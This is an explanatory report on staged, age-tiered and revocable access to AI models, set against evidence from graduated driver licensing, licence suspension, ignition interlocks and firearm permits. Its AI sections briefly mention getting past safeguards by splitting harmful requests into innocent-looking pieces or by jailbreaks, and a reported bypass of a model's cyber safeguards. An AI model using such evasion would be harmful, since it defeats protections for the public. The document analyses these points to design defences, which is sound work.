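# Graduated, Age-Tiered and Revocable Access to Powerful AI

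## What staged access to AI means

Staged access to AI means giving people different levels of access to a system's capabilities, and reducing or revoking that access after misuse. Driving licenses and many gun permits work this way. A company that offers an AI model decides what anyone may do with it, then allows more to people who are old enough, have proved their identity, or have shown that they can handle the extra capability. So far companies have done this mainly in computer security and biology, where an answer that helps a defender or a doctor can also help an attacker.

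OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, published in May 2026, gives an example of staged access. A user asks for code that exploits a known flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites, to check that a fix works. An ordinary account gets either a warning about cybersecurity risk or a refusal with an offer of safer help, such as a scanner that looks for affected versions. A security professional whom OpenAI has vetted gets the exploit, a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, and instructions. If the same professional then asks to run the exploit against a live machine, the model refuses. OpenAI reserves that ability for a smaller group with access to a more permissive model.

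A 15-year-old who types the same request as the professional gets a different response because the two have different accounts. The teenager cannot apply for greater access, since OpenAI accepts individual applicants to its security program only from the age of 18. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company also moves anyone who states an age between 13 and 17, or whom its software estimates to be under 18, into a version with added protections on subjects such as self-harm and violence.

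### The basic terms

An access tier is a level of permission that determines which AI capabilities a user can reach. A capability unlock is the step that gives a user a capability blocked by default; for the professional, that step was OpenAI's approval. In a trusted access program, an AI company gives vetted users reduced safeguards or access to a restricted model. Revocation means withdrawing some or all of the access the company granted earlier. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a catalog of responses to problems that arise after a model's release, includes several forms of partial withdrawal, such as limiting users' ability to retrain the model, cutting its connection to the web and other tools, and ruling out particular uses.

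Dual-use describes anything useful for both protective and harmful ends. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but so does someone who wants to alter a virus to escape the immune system, and the wording of the question doesn't show which of them is asking. A provider that looks only at content will therefore turn away some legitimate users and help some dangerous ones. An attacker can get such help by splitting a plainly harmful request into innocent-looking questions.

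Wybitul proposes refusing such requests by default and letting users with verified credentials unlock them, category by category. Where the provider already refuses, this looks like a clear gain, because legitimate users can get access by passing a check, provided the check is hard to cheat. If the provider currently answers, a new gate restricts access that honest users already have. Wybitul estimates that even a crude gate on every question about pathogens would add friction to only 0.85 percent of queries, though the estimate comes from general usage data, not a trial of a working system.

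### Age, competence and trustworthiness

The three separate reasons for putting a person on one tier rather than another are age, competence and trustworthiness. Age is a proxy for maturity. Competence is the ability to use a capability properly, and trustworthiness is the likelihood that a person will use it for acceptable ends.

A driving license mixes all three. The state sets a minimum age, an examiner tests whether the applicant can drive, and the authorities can suspend the license if the driver breaks the rules. The mixture causes little confusion on the road, because a driver who cannot steer or brake endangers everyone nearby, whatever their intentions.

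In computer security, the three do not always occur together. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on its early language model GPT-2, ranks potential abusers by skill and resources, with state-sponsored groups at the top. Skill makes an attacker more dangerous. A certificate in penetration testing, which is breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weak points, shows that the holder is able to use a powerful model. It is much weaker evidence of what the holder will use the model for, although it does link the account to a named person whose career could suffer if they misused it.

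Evidence that a user is trustworthy has to come from their identity, employer and permission to test a given system before they are admitted, and from their conduct afterwards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes using both kinds of evidence. Only vetted groups would get access to dangerous models, and users who often set off the safety monitors would face further restrictions.

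Age rules serve two purposes that are easy to confuse. The teen version of ChatGPT protects the teenager, while a minimum age for hacking tools protects other people. Age is a crude filter for protecting others, because it excludes a 15-year-old who looks for bugs with the owner's permission but lets in a 40-year-old extortionist.

Unlike driving tests, some AI proposals also consider how much other people benefit from a user's access. The sample tiers in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for favoring cyber defenders, give the fullest access to organizations such as the makers of major operating systems. This is partly because an attack on them would do unusually wide damage, and partly because their security is good, so attackers are less likely to steal their credentials.

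### Why staging needs a hosted model

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers. Users send requests through an account, and the provider can examine both the request and the account before returning an answer. It can also run a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The provider can make the classifier stricter for some accounts than for others, and can switch off the whole service.

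Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, did all of this within a few weeks in 2026. On June 9 it released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public, but an older, weaker model took over whenever classifiers detected a request in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep out foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. General access to Fable 5 did not return until July 1. A host can stop a model within hours, but if it does not know who its users are, it may have to cut off all of them.

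An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run, so nobody can withdraw access to a copy. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a trained model as both information, which people can copy and alter, and a tool, which people can use. A host can let people use the tool in certain ways while keeping the information. Publishing only some of the information does not give the same control. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the final piece of code that produces text, because its output was often offensive. Users could not use the chatbot at all unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, and then they could use it without restriction.

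According to Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that publishes a model for download can no longer monitor or rate-limit its use, revoke access or update the safeguards on copies already downloaded. License keys and encrypted model files offer partial control, but Shevlane calls controlling software on someone else's machine an uphill struggle. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) ranks access control as the most consequential layer of defense for biological models because it determines whether anyone can enforce the later layers. Because releasing a model for download is irreversible, *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) urges companies to be especially wary of dangerous capabilities before doing so.

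### From GPT-2 to trusted access

The first well-known attempt at staged access released a model in steps over time. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). It feared that people would use the larger versions for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. Meanwhile, four research organizations studied the model under partnerships that gave them access to versions the public did not yet have.

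Solaiman and colleagues reported minimal evidence of misuse, but this is weak support for the delay. OpenAI was watching public forums, where a government or a serious criminal group would not announce its plans, and it could not know what an immediate release would have led to. Outsiders also copied the work, and one group published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. OpenAI concluded that withholding a model it had already described would not stop a motivated actor.

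Structured access is Shevlane's term for a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system that the user never possesses. His model case was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered from 2020 only through its own servers. The company approved users and sorted uses into permitted, forbidden and case-by-case. Shevlane did not count GPT-2 as an example, because its smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at the risky things, and anybody could modify them. His chapter already describes most parts of today's schemes: setting tiers for different kinds of user, monitoring use, blocking people who break the rules, and withdrawing capabilities that turn out to be unsafe.

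Shevlane also addresses the main political objection, that such a system centralizes power in the hands of developers with a commercial interest. He replies that governments can write the rules, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors, and that making a technology freely available does not necessarily spread power. Handcuffs, for example, are widely available but mostly strengthen the police. The first reply depends on governments writing good rules, and in the programs of 2026 the companies still decide whom to admit, with some government involvement.

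Hosting can also fail as a control if the model's files leak. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the files, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release began, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

The idea of identity checks for AI came from banking, where know-your-customer rules require banks to establish who their clients are, chiefly to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed the same duty for companies that rent out the computing power needed to train advanced AI, and proposed letting the government require them to refuse customers of concern. In early 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed identity checks on foreign customers of American providers. *Governing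 Through the Cloud* (2024) judged this feasible because these firms already collect much of the necessary information. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposed extending such checks worldwide and tying them to licenses. All of these proposals apply to customers who rent large amounts of computing power, so they would not cover someone who asks a finished chatbot a dangerous question.

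*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) suggested that a developer might use identity checks to serve a dangerous model to university virologists and withhold it from others. Developers first put this kind of restriction into practice in computer security. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for wide release, to about 40 organizations, while OpenAI added tiers that opened stronger capabilities to users who passed stricter verification. Anthropic has since moved toward letting users apply for access, and its *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October.

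### What has to go right for harm to fall

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) uses the term Misuse Chain for the steps that must all happen before a misuse causes harm. Staged access tries to break that chain at the point where a person seeks access to a capability. It can reduce harm only if it covers the dangerous capability, admits mostly safe users, its operators detect misuse and can withdraw access, and no substitute is easy to get.

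Coverage fails when a dangerous request gets past the classifier, either split into harmless-looking pieces or through a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to produce what its safeguards should block. A provider can compensate by blocking a wider range of requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, knowing that this would also block many benign ones. Admission will never be perfect, because documents can't show what a user intends and thieves can take over an honest user's account. Imperfect admission is tolerable if the provider notices misuse and acts on it, which requires keeping records. Anthropic retains all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days.

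How much withdrawing access achieves depends on the kind of harm. Closing an account will disrupt a hacking campaign that needs the model's help for weeks, but it won't stop someone who already has the single set of instructions they wanted. Preventing the second kind of harm depends almost entirely on coverage and admission.

Staged access can fail when people can get the same capability from another model. The June export controls on Fable 5 followed a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic then found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Stopping Fable 5 from doing so also blocked some harmless requests, and it denied an attacker very little. Once open-weight models reach a given capability, such substitutes are permanently available.

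A hypothetical example shows how the conditions combine. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a capability. The access checks apply to 90 of them, rejecting 80 and wrongly admitting 10. The provider catches 5 of those 10 in time, so the regime stops 85 people in total. If half of the 85 can do the same damage with another tool, the regime prevents about 42 cases of harm. If nine in ten can, it prevents 8 or 9. Halving the admission errors would raise the number stopped only to 87 or 88. When good substitutes exist, stricter vetting therefore prevents little additional harm and still burdens every honest applicant.

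Restricting access to AI may reduce legitimate use by more than it reduces misuse. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They consider restrictions on capabilities justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to intervene.

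## Graduated licensing and suspension in driving

Graduated driver licensing (GDL) lets new drivers onto the road in three stages. Learners may drive only with a fully licensed driver beside them. In the intermediate stage they may drive alone, but not late at night and, in many US states, not with a group of young passengers. The full license lifts those limits. According to *The association between graduated driver licensing laws and travel behaviors among adolescents*, Florida introduced the first such law in the US in 1996, and all 50 states had some version by January 2012. Researchers have compared crashes before and after these laws, and between states with strict and lax ones, so the evidence on staged access is so far much firmer for driving than for AI.

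Nearly all US graduated licensing laws apply only to people under 18, so someone who starts at 18 can usually skip the long learner period and the restrictions. When Foss, Masten and Martell (2014) published *Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure*, New Jersey was the only state that put older beginners through the full process. The age cutoff could cause displacement, in which a restriction moves some of the harm to another age, place or tool instead of preventing it.

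### Two ways the stages could work

*A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2025) reports that new drivers are most likely to crash in their first two or three months of driving alone, and that their risk falls to adult levels after about a year and a half to two years. Graduated driver licensing (GDL) could reduce these crashes by limiting exposure, since teenagers who cannot drive alone until they are older, or cannot drive late at night with several friends in the car, have fewer chances to crash in the most dangerous conditions. Months of supervised practice might also make them better drivers by the time they drive alone.

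Any benefit of graduated licensing that comes from limited exposure should end when the limits do, while any benefit from practice should last. The limits can also reduce practice, since a teenager who drives less at 16 and 17 reaches 18 with less experience.

Researchers often count crashes per head of population, not per licensed driver. On that measure, a law that only delays licensing will lower the crash rate for 16-year-olds, even if nobody drives any better. The measure is still valid, because keeping 16-year-olds off the road does prevent crashes, but a lower rate at 16 cannot show whether the training worked.

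There is fairly good evidence that restricting when and with whom teenagers can drive reduces crashes. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* (McCartt et al., 2010) compared US states from 1996 to 2007, using the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's ratings of their laws. Fatal crash rates among 15- to 17-year-olds were 30 percent lower under laws rated good than under laws rated poor, and 11 percent lower under laws rated fair. Stricter night limits and passenger limits of zero or one were associated with larger reductions. An analysis by Fell and colleagues, summarized by the US National Institutes of Health, estimated that passenger limits cut fatal crashes with teenage passengers by 9 percent among drivers aged 16 and 17, and that night limits cut nighttime crashes among drivers of that age who had been drinking by 13 percent.

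### Fewer crashes among 16-year-olds

The broadest review is *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, a systematic review by Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling in the Cochrane Library. They found 34 studies of 21 programs, 16 of them in the US and the others in Canada, New Zealand and Australia, along with two analyses covering more than 40 US states. Crash rates fell in every jurisdiction and for every type of crash. Among 16-year-olds, the median fall in the first year was 15.5 percent for all crashes and 21 percent for crashes causing injury. Both figures are per head of population and adjusted for other trends.

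Each of those medians comes from only five studies, and the results varied widely. The fall in all crashes ranged from 8 to 27 percent, and the fall in injury crashes from 2 to 46 percent. The programs and methods differed so much that the reviewers did not pool the results into a single estimate. They also could not say which parts of GDL helped most. Their searches ended in 2009, before researchers had closely studied outcomes for older teenagers.

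Still, such consistent results would be hard to explain by chance. The main uncertainty is how much of the gain at 16 remains once the same generation turns 18.

### More fatal crashes among 18-year-olds

Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall addressed that question in a 2011 paper in *JAMA*. The paper grew out of Masten's doctoral dissertation, *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems* (2011), which includes the submitted manuscript. They counted every driver aged 16 to 19 involved in a fatal crash in a car, van, pickup or sport utility vehicle in the US from 1986 to 2007. They grouped the counts by state, age and quarter, which gave 4,488 state-quarters for each age.

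They then sorted the quarters by the law in force. A state had GDL if 16-year-olds had to hold a learner's permit for at least three months and then faced either a night limit starting before 1 a.m. or a limit of one young passenger. Programs with both limits were classed as stronger than those with only one. The comparison group consisted of quarters with none of the main elements of GDL.

Where no GDL elements applied, 47 of every 100,000 teenagers aged 16 to 19 were drivers in a fatal crash each year, compared with 30 under stronger programs. GDL may not explain the whole difference, because it arrived late in the period, when roads were already getting safer, and states differed in many other ways. The researchers therefore adjusted for each state's long-term trend, the season, unemployment, fuel use, the fatal crash rates of older drivers, and laws on speed limits, seatbelts and alcohol.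 The table gives Masten's adjusted results, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Age of driver | Stronger programs | Weaker programs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26% lower (35% to 16% lower) | 16% lower (25% to 6% lower) |
| 17 | 9% lower (17% lower to 1% higher) | 2% lower (8% lower to 4% higher) |
| 18 | 12% higher (1% to 23% higher) | 10% higher (3% to 18% higher) |
| 19 | 5% higher (2% lower to 13% higher) | No difference (8% lower to 8% higher) |
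| 16 to 19 together | 3% lower (8% lower to 3% higher) | 1% lower (5% lower to 3% higher) |

According to the medical news site MDedge, the researchers estimated in the published paper that from 1996 GDL was associated with 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-old drivers and 1,086 more involving 18-year-old drivers. The increase at 18 offsets about four-fifths of the reduction at 16, leaving a net reduction of 262 crashes for the two ages, or about 22 a year nationwide.

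A 12 percent increase at 18 can offset most of a 26 percent decrease at 16 because 18-year-olds are in more fatal crashes to begin with. Over the whole study period, an average of 28.2 per 100,000 16-year-olds were drivers in a fatal crash each year, compared with 46.2 per 100,000 18-year-olds. As a rough estimate based on applying the percentages to those averages, stronger programs would prevent about 7 crashes per 100,000 people at 16 and add 5 or 6 at 18. Weaker programs would prevent and add about the same number, between 4 and 5. Foss said in a statement from the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health that stronger programs prevented many more crashes at 16 without a matching increase at 18.

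The net figure leaves out 17- and 19-year-olds, for whom the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. The submitted manuscript included them and reported 1,780 fewer drivers in fatal crashes at ages 16 and 17 and 1,343 more at 18 and 19, a net reduction of 437. The confidence interval for all four ages combined includes zero. The study gives strong evidence that GDL reduces fatal crashes among 16-year-olds, but only weak evidence that it does so among teenagers as a whole.

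The results also depend heavily on whether a study adjusts for each state's trend. Critics argue that if a state tightens its rules gradually, the adjustment will remove some of the rules' benefit from the estimate. Masten and his coauthors replied that they had at least ten years of pre-GDL data for each state, which should be enough to separate the trend from the effect of the rules. McCartt and colleagues did not make this adjustment, and they found larger benefits for younger teenagers and no increase for older ones. This difference in method probably explains much of the disagreement.

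### Why crashes might rise at 18

The explanation that drew the most attention is that teenagers avoid the rules by waiting until 18 to get a license, so more 18-year-old drivers are beginners. Masten and his coauthors could not test this because the only national count of young license holders was unreliable.

Tefft, Williams and Grabowski (2013) surveyed 1,039 people aged 18 to 20 for *Timing of Driver's License Acquisition and Reasons for Delay among Young People*. Only 54 percent had a license before they turned 18. The most common reasons people gave for waiting were that they had no car, could get around without one or could not afford to drive. Few mentioned graduated driver licensing (GDL). If people had been waiting for the rules to expire, many should have got a license soon after turning 18, but fewer than one in three of the 19- and 20-year-olds who had no license at 18 got one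 before 19.

Income affected when teenagers got a license far more than any wish to avoid the graduated driver licensing (GDL) rules did. In households earning $60,000 or more, 72 percent had a license before 18, compared with 25 percent in households earning under $20,000. GDL therefore misses a large share of poorer teenagers, whether or not its rules lead anyone to delay getting a license.

The survey doesn't settle the matter, because it has no comparison from before GDL and relies on people's own accounts of their motives. An earlier survey that Tefft and colleagues cite gave a somewhat different result, with 24 percent of 18-year-olds who had no learner's permit saying in 2010 that the licensing requirements were a hassle. Licensing records also suggest that GDL delays some people. Foss and colleagues found that people who got their first license at 18 made up 11 percent of new drivers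 in California before GDL and 15 percent afterwards. In North Carolina their share rose from 7 to 12 percent, while the share who started at 16 fell from 47 to 36 percent. Some of this shift may come from migration or the cost of driving. But GDL can also delay people who aren't trying to avoid it, because it makes the process longer.

Another possible explanation is that teenagers who still get a license at 16 drive less under the restrictions, so they turn 18 with less experience. If this effect were large, people who started at 16 under GDL should do worse in their third year of driving, when they are 18 or 19, than people who started at 16 under the old rules.

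Foss and colleagues found no sign of that. They followed a sample of about 517,000 new drivers in California and all 1.1 million in North Carolina until each driver's first crash, for up to three years. Of the Californians who started at 16 and had no crash in their first two years, about 10 percent crashed in the third year under the old rules and about 9 percent under GDL. In North Carolina the figures were about 13 and 11 percent. Crash rates were falling for new drivers of most ages in North Carolina, which makes GDL look more effective there, but they were rising for most other new drivers in California. The figures include crashes of every severity, and most were minor, so a rise confined to fatal crashes could go undetected.

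The rise at 18 could also be a statistical accident or a product of the method. The confidence interval for 18-year-olds starts at 1 percent under stronger programs, barely above no effect, and at 3 percent under weaker ones. According to Tefft and colleagues, some researchers had found more fatal crashes among 18- and 19-year-olds in states with strong GDL, others fewer, and others no relationship. By 2014 Foss and Masten themselves, writing with Martell, reported that newer studies had generally found no increase in crashes at 18 and no notable increase in licensing at that age.

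The increase at 18 is possible but unproven, and the estimate of 1,086 extra crashes is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle. The net reduction of 262 crashes for the two ages therefore looks pessimistic. If the true increase at 18 were half as large, the net reduction would be about 800.

### Beginners who start at 18

People who start driving at 18 are a high-risk group, whether or not GDL causes more crashes at that age. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) followed people under 25 who first took the driving test in Ohio in 2018. Ohio required applicants under 18 to hold a permit for six months, practice for 50 hours, take 24 hours of theory lessons and spend 8 hours on the road with an instructor. Applicants aged 18 or over didn't have to do any of this.

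In their first year with a license, drivers who started at 16 had 129.7 crashes per 1,000 drivers. The rate was 158.3 for those who started at 17 and 179.9 for those who started at 18, the highest of any group. It was 156.2 for those who started at 19 or 20, and 130.5 for those who started between 21 and 24. On the driving test, 37.5 percent of the 18-year-olds failed at the first attempt, compared with 21.6 percent of the 16-year-olds.

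Part of the gap comes from who starts late. Drivers from the poorest tenth of neighborhoods had 176.1 crashes per 1,000 in the first year, and drivers from the richest tenth had 98.4. After Walshe and colleagues adjusted for neighborhood, test results and time spent with a permit, the 16-year-olds' crash rate was 19 percent lower than the 18-year-olds', compared with 28 percent lower before the adjustment. But the study has no mileage data, and the younger drivers were still under restrictions during much of that year, so it cannot separate the effect of better preparation from that of less driving in risky conditions.

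Foss and colleagues found a similar pattern for serious crashes. Under GDL, people who started driving at 16, 17 and 18 had similar overall crash rates in their first year, but those who started at 18 were the most likely to be in a crash that injured someone. This was already true in California before GDL. For people there who started at 18, the risk of an injury or fatal crash after six months of driving was 2.82 times that of beginners aged 25 to 54 under the old rules and 2.84 times under GDL. For those who started at 16, the ratio fell from 2.68 to 2.37. GDL therefore seems to have made the youngest beginners safer but hardly changed the risk for those who started at 18.

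The obvious remedy is to apply the stages to beginners of any age. Northern Ireland did much of this on October 1, 2026, when it launched what Jervis, in *Graduated driving licence scheme launched in the UK*, describes as the UK's first graduated scheme. It covers new learners of any age, according to 4ni's *Kimmins Meets St Colman's Students Ahead Of Graduated Driver Licensing Launch* (2026). Under the rules set out in 4ni's *Assembly Approves Graduated Driver Licensing For October Rollout* (2026), learners in cars must train for at least six months and complete a logbook before the test, and new drivers must display a special plate for two years. The limit on passengers at night applies only to new drivers under 24. Someone who waits until 18 to start driving therefore avoids none of these rules. It is too early to know how the scheme affects crashes.

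Foss and colleagues were less sure that extending the existing US rules would help much. People who got their license at 17 had also gone through GDL, and their crash rates had barely changed, so it isn't clear why the same rules should do more for 18-year-olds.

### Required practice and training

There is only poor US evidence that requiring more hours of practice reduces crashes, as it ought to if GDL made people better drivers. McCartt and colleagues found no independent link between required hours and fatal crash rates. In his dissertation, Masten examined each part of GDL separately and found that practice hours were the only part for which no version was associated with fewer fatal crashes among 16- to 19-year-olds overall. Fatal crashes at 18 were 20 percent higher where younger teenagers had to complete 50 to 60 hours. It is hard to see how extra practice could cause that, which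 is a reason not to read too much into any single figure from an analysis with so many overlapping rules.

The length of the learner period looks more promising, though researchers disagree about it too. Masten found that a required period of 9 to 12 months was associated with a 26 percent lower fatal crash rate at age 16, after adjusting for the minimum age for each stage. McCartt and colleagues found no link once they accounted for the delay in solo driving that a longer learner period causes.

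The most recent review, *The effectiveness of mandating supervised driving practice requirements* (2026), covers 18 studies published between 2003 and 2024. It reports consistent support for longer permit periods and structured training, which were associated with fewer crashes and traffic offenses in the early months of driving alone. Learners with more supervised experience also tended to be safer, but the evidence for requiring any particular number of hours was mixed. There was very little evidence on whether learners should have to practice in varied conditions. One possible explanation for the mixed evidence on hours is that more practice makes learners safer, but requiring a set number of hours does little to change how much they practice. Careful families may practice a lot without a rule, and others may report hours they didn't complete.

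Only a randomized trial can separate the effect of training from differences between the people who get it and those who don't, and there has been just one for professional on-road training. In that trial, published in 1983, researchers in DeKalb County, Georgia, assigned teenagers to training or no training. A later reanalysis found 13.1 percent fewer crashes among the trained group in the first six months, but the benefit did not persist. Training may also have led some teenagers to get a license sooner, which would put more high-risk drivers on the road.

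Walshe and colleagues are running a new trial in Pennsylvania. They plan to assign about 1,000 learners to six hours with an instructor, a two-hour online course on spotting hazards, or a course on vehicle safety that teaches no driving skills. The main measure of safety will be how often a phone app records participants braking hard in their first two months with a license. Hard braking is a stand-in for crashes, which would be too few in a trial of this size to compare the groups. The researchers expect to finish collecting data in December 2027.

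### Driving after suspension

A staged system also needs a way to take access back, and for drivers this usually means suspending or revoking the license. *The Problem of Suspended and Revoked Drivers who Avoid Detection* (Parrish, 2013), a report for California's Department of Motor Vehicles, cites several studies in which suspension reduced traffic violations, crashes and repeat drunk driving.

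Parrish cites estimates that as many as 75 percent of drivers with a suspended or revoked license keep driving, although they say they drive less and more carefully to avoid attention. These changes may explain how suspension reduces crashes even though so many people ignore it.

Suspended drivers are about three times as likely as validly licensed drivers to be in a crash, and about three times as likely to cause a fatal one. People who ignore a suspension are therefore, on average, people the state has good reason to keep off the road. The higher rates don't show that suspension fails or makes drivers dangerous, because states suspend people largely for driving badly, and this group would have a high crash rate in any case.

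Enforcement is difficult because a suspended license can look like a valid one. Police in Sacramento recorded the license numbers of 13,705 drivers at 17 checkpoints between December 2012 and August 2013, and Parrish later checked them against the state database. About 3 percent of the drivers, or roughly 400 people, had a suspended or revoked license. Of these, 41 percent got through the checkpoint undetected because they showed a card they should have surrendered. Officers usually spent less than 30 seconds on each car and did not look the driver up.

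Part of the problem was clerical. Police normally take a drunk driver's license at arrest, and the checkpoints caught these drivers more often than others. Drivers who had failed to prove they had insurance were more likely to get through. For 89 percent of them, the mailed suspension order would not have told them to hand in their license. Parrish recommended rewriting the orders and giving police card readers that check a license's status on the spot.

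States also suspend licenses for reasons that have little or nothing to do with driving. In California these include missing a court date, failing to pay a fine or court judgment, and graffiti. When Parrish wrote, about 1.3 million Californians had a suspended or revoked license at any given time. Suspension for an unpaid debt imposes the same loss as suspension for drunk driving, without the same safety reason, and it adds to the number of people the police must find. It may also make a suspended license a less useful warning sign of dangerous driving. Parrish reports higher crash rates among drivers suspended for any reason, but we can't infer from the group's average how dangerous a driver is when he or she merely failed to pay a judgment.

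### Ignition interlocks

An ignition interlock enforces a limit without relying on police to catch violations. The driver has to blow into the device before starting the car, and the engine won't start if the breath test shows too much alcohol. Because the device restricts only drunk driving, the person can still drive to work. A license suspension bans all driving, but it doesn't physically stop the person from using a car.

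Maryland tested interlocks in two randomized trials with drivers who had repeated alcohol-related traffic violations. The first trial required at least two such violations in the previous five years, or three in the previous ten, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department register of program evaluations. In both trials, researchers compared drivers who had to use an interlock with drivers who faced the usual penalties. Random assignment makes these results more trustworthy than most of the evidence on GDL, because the interlock group was not made up of people already more willing to change.

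*Effects of Ignition Interlock License Restrictions on Drivers With Multiple Alcohol Offenses* (Beck, Rauch and colleagues, 1999) reports a trial of a one-year interlock restriction. A second trial, by Rauch, Ahlin and colleagues (2010), tested a two-year restriction on 1,927 drivers who were eligible to get their licenses back. Both restrictions greatly reduced offenses while the interlock was in the car, according to *Maryland Ignition Interlock License Restriction (Policy)*, an entry in Blueprints' register of tested programs. The reduction did not last after the one-year restriction ended.

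The two-year restriction had a longer effect. Drivers in the interlock group were 36 percent less likely to commit another alcohol-related driving offense during the two years with the device, 26 percent less likely in the two years after its removal, and 32 percent less likely over all four years. Rauch and colleagues were the first to report a lower rate of offending after removal, so the evidence for a lasting benefit comes from one trial. The second year may have given drivers time to form a habit, but no one randomly assigned drivers to one year or two, so the trials' results could differ for other reasons. Both trials measured recorded violations, which miss drunk drivers whom the police never stop.

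Drivers who use an interlock seem to learn to plan their drinking around driving rather than to drink less. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* describes a study of 300 offenders in Canada whose blood, hair and urine researchers tested for signs of drinking when the device was installed and again when it was removed. Interlock users generally fail fewer breath tests over time. Yet the Canadian offenders were drinking as much at the end as at the beginning and had apparently changed when they drank so that they could still drive. This is enough to prevent drunk driving as long as they keep doing it.

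*Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers*, a 2001 review, reports that fewer than 10 percent of offenders chose an interlock when the alternative was a suspended license. It attributes this to most offenders preferring to drive illegally while suspended. An optional interlock will therefore miss most of the people it is meant for, as long as driving without a license remains easy to get away with. Maryland avoided this problem in its two-year trial by making the device a condition of getting the license back.

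## Permits, age limits and removal orders for firearms

Few gun laws have stages like those of a driving license, and most only determine whether a person may buy a gun. Some US states require a permit from the police before a purchase, some set a higher minimum age than federal law does, and some let courts take guns away from people who have become dangerous. Researchers judge these laws mainly by how gun deaths change after a state adopts or repeals one.

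Suicides and homicides need to be considered separately because a law can reduce one without affecting the other. Doucette, Meyerson and colleagues (2024) report in *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* that 48,830 Americans died from firearm injuries in 2021, about 54 percent by suicide and 43 percent by homicide.

### How a permit differs from a check at the counter

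Under federal law, a licensed dealer must run a background check before handing over a gun. The buyer fills in a form, and the dealer submits it by phone or computer to the National Instant Criminal Background Check System, which the FBI runs. The check usually takes minutes, but if the FBI has not finished after three business days, the dealer can go ahead with the sale. Federal law requires no check when a private individual sells a gun, although Doucette and colleagues count 21 states that require one for most private handgun sales.

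A permit-to-purchase law puts the main check before the sale. The buyer applies to state or local police, often in person and with fingerprints, which make it harder to use someone else's identity than a driving license does. The police search local, state and federal records. Some states also require training, such as the eight hours required by Connecticut's 1995 law, according to Connecticut Public (2015). Applicants who pass get a permit, which they need to buy from any seller the law covers, including private sellers. Permits generally expire after a set period, and the authorities can revoke one sooner if the holder stops being eligible. Revocation prevents further purchases, but someone still has to collect the guns the person already owns.

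If the authorities are slow, a buyer at the counter may get the gun anyway, while a permit applicant has to wait. Delaware's permit law took effect on November 16, 2025 (Delaware News, 2025). Some buyers were still waiting for the federal check that day, and the Delaware State Police told them in an *Advisory* (2025) that they now needed a permit as well, unless state law exempted them.

Permit checks may also catch more people. Siegel (2024), in *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, notes that a check at the counter may cover only a federal database. State records more reliably show the lesser offenses and court orders that bar someone from owning a gun, such as domestic violence misdemeanors, stalking and restraining orders. Having to appear before the police may also discourage straw purchases, in which a person who can pass the check buys a gun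 for someone who can't. Doucette and colleagues cite a survey of people who knew Baltimore's underground gun market, in which 40 percent said it had become harder to find a gun after Maryland introduced handgun licensing in 2013.

### Rules that depend on the weapon or the buyer's age

Colorado has one of the few regimes with something like tiers. Everytown's *Which states require background checks and/or permits to purchase handguns?*, a guide from a gun control advocacy group, lists a background check for every gun and an additional permit for assault weapons. Since August 1, 2026, buyers of most of the semi-automatic guns named in a new law have needed a card tied to a safety course, according to the gun owners' association USCCA. The tier depends on the weapon, and buyers don't earn access to more powerful guns by handling simpler ones safely for a few years, as new drivers earn the right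 to drive at night. The card requirement is four months old, too new for any evidence on deaths.

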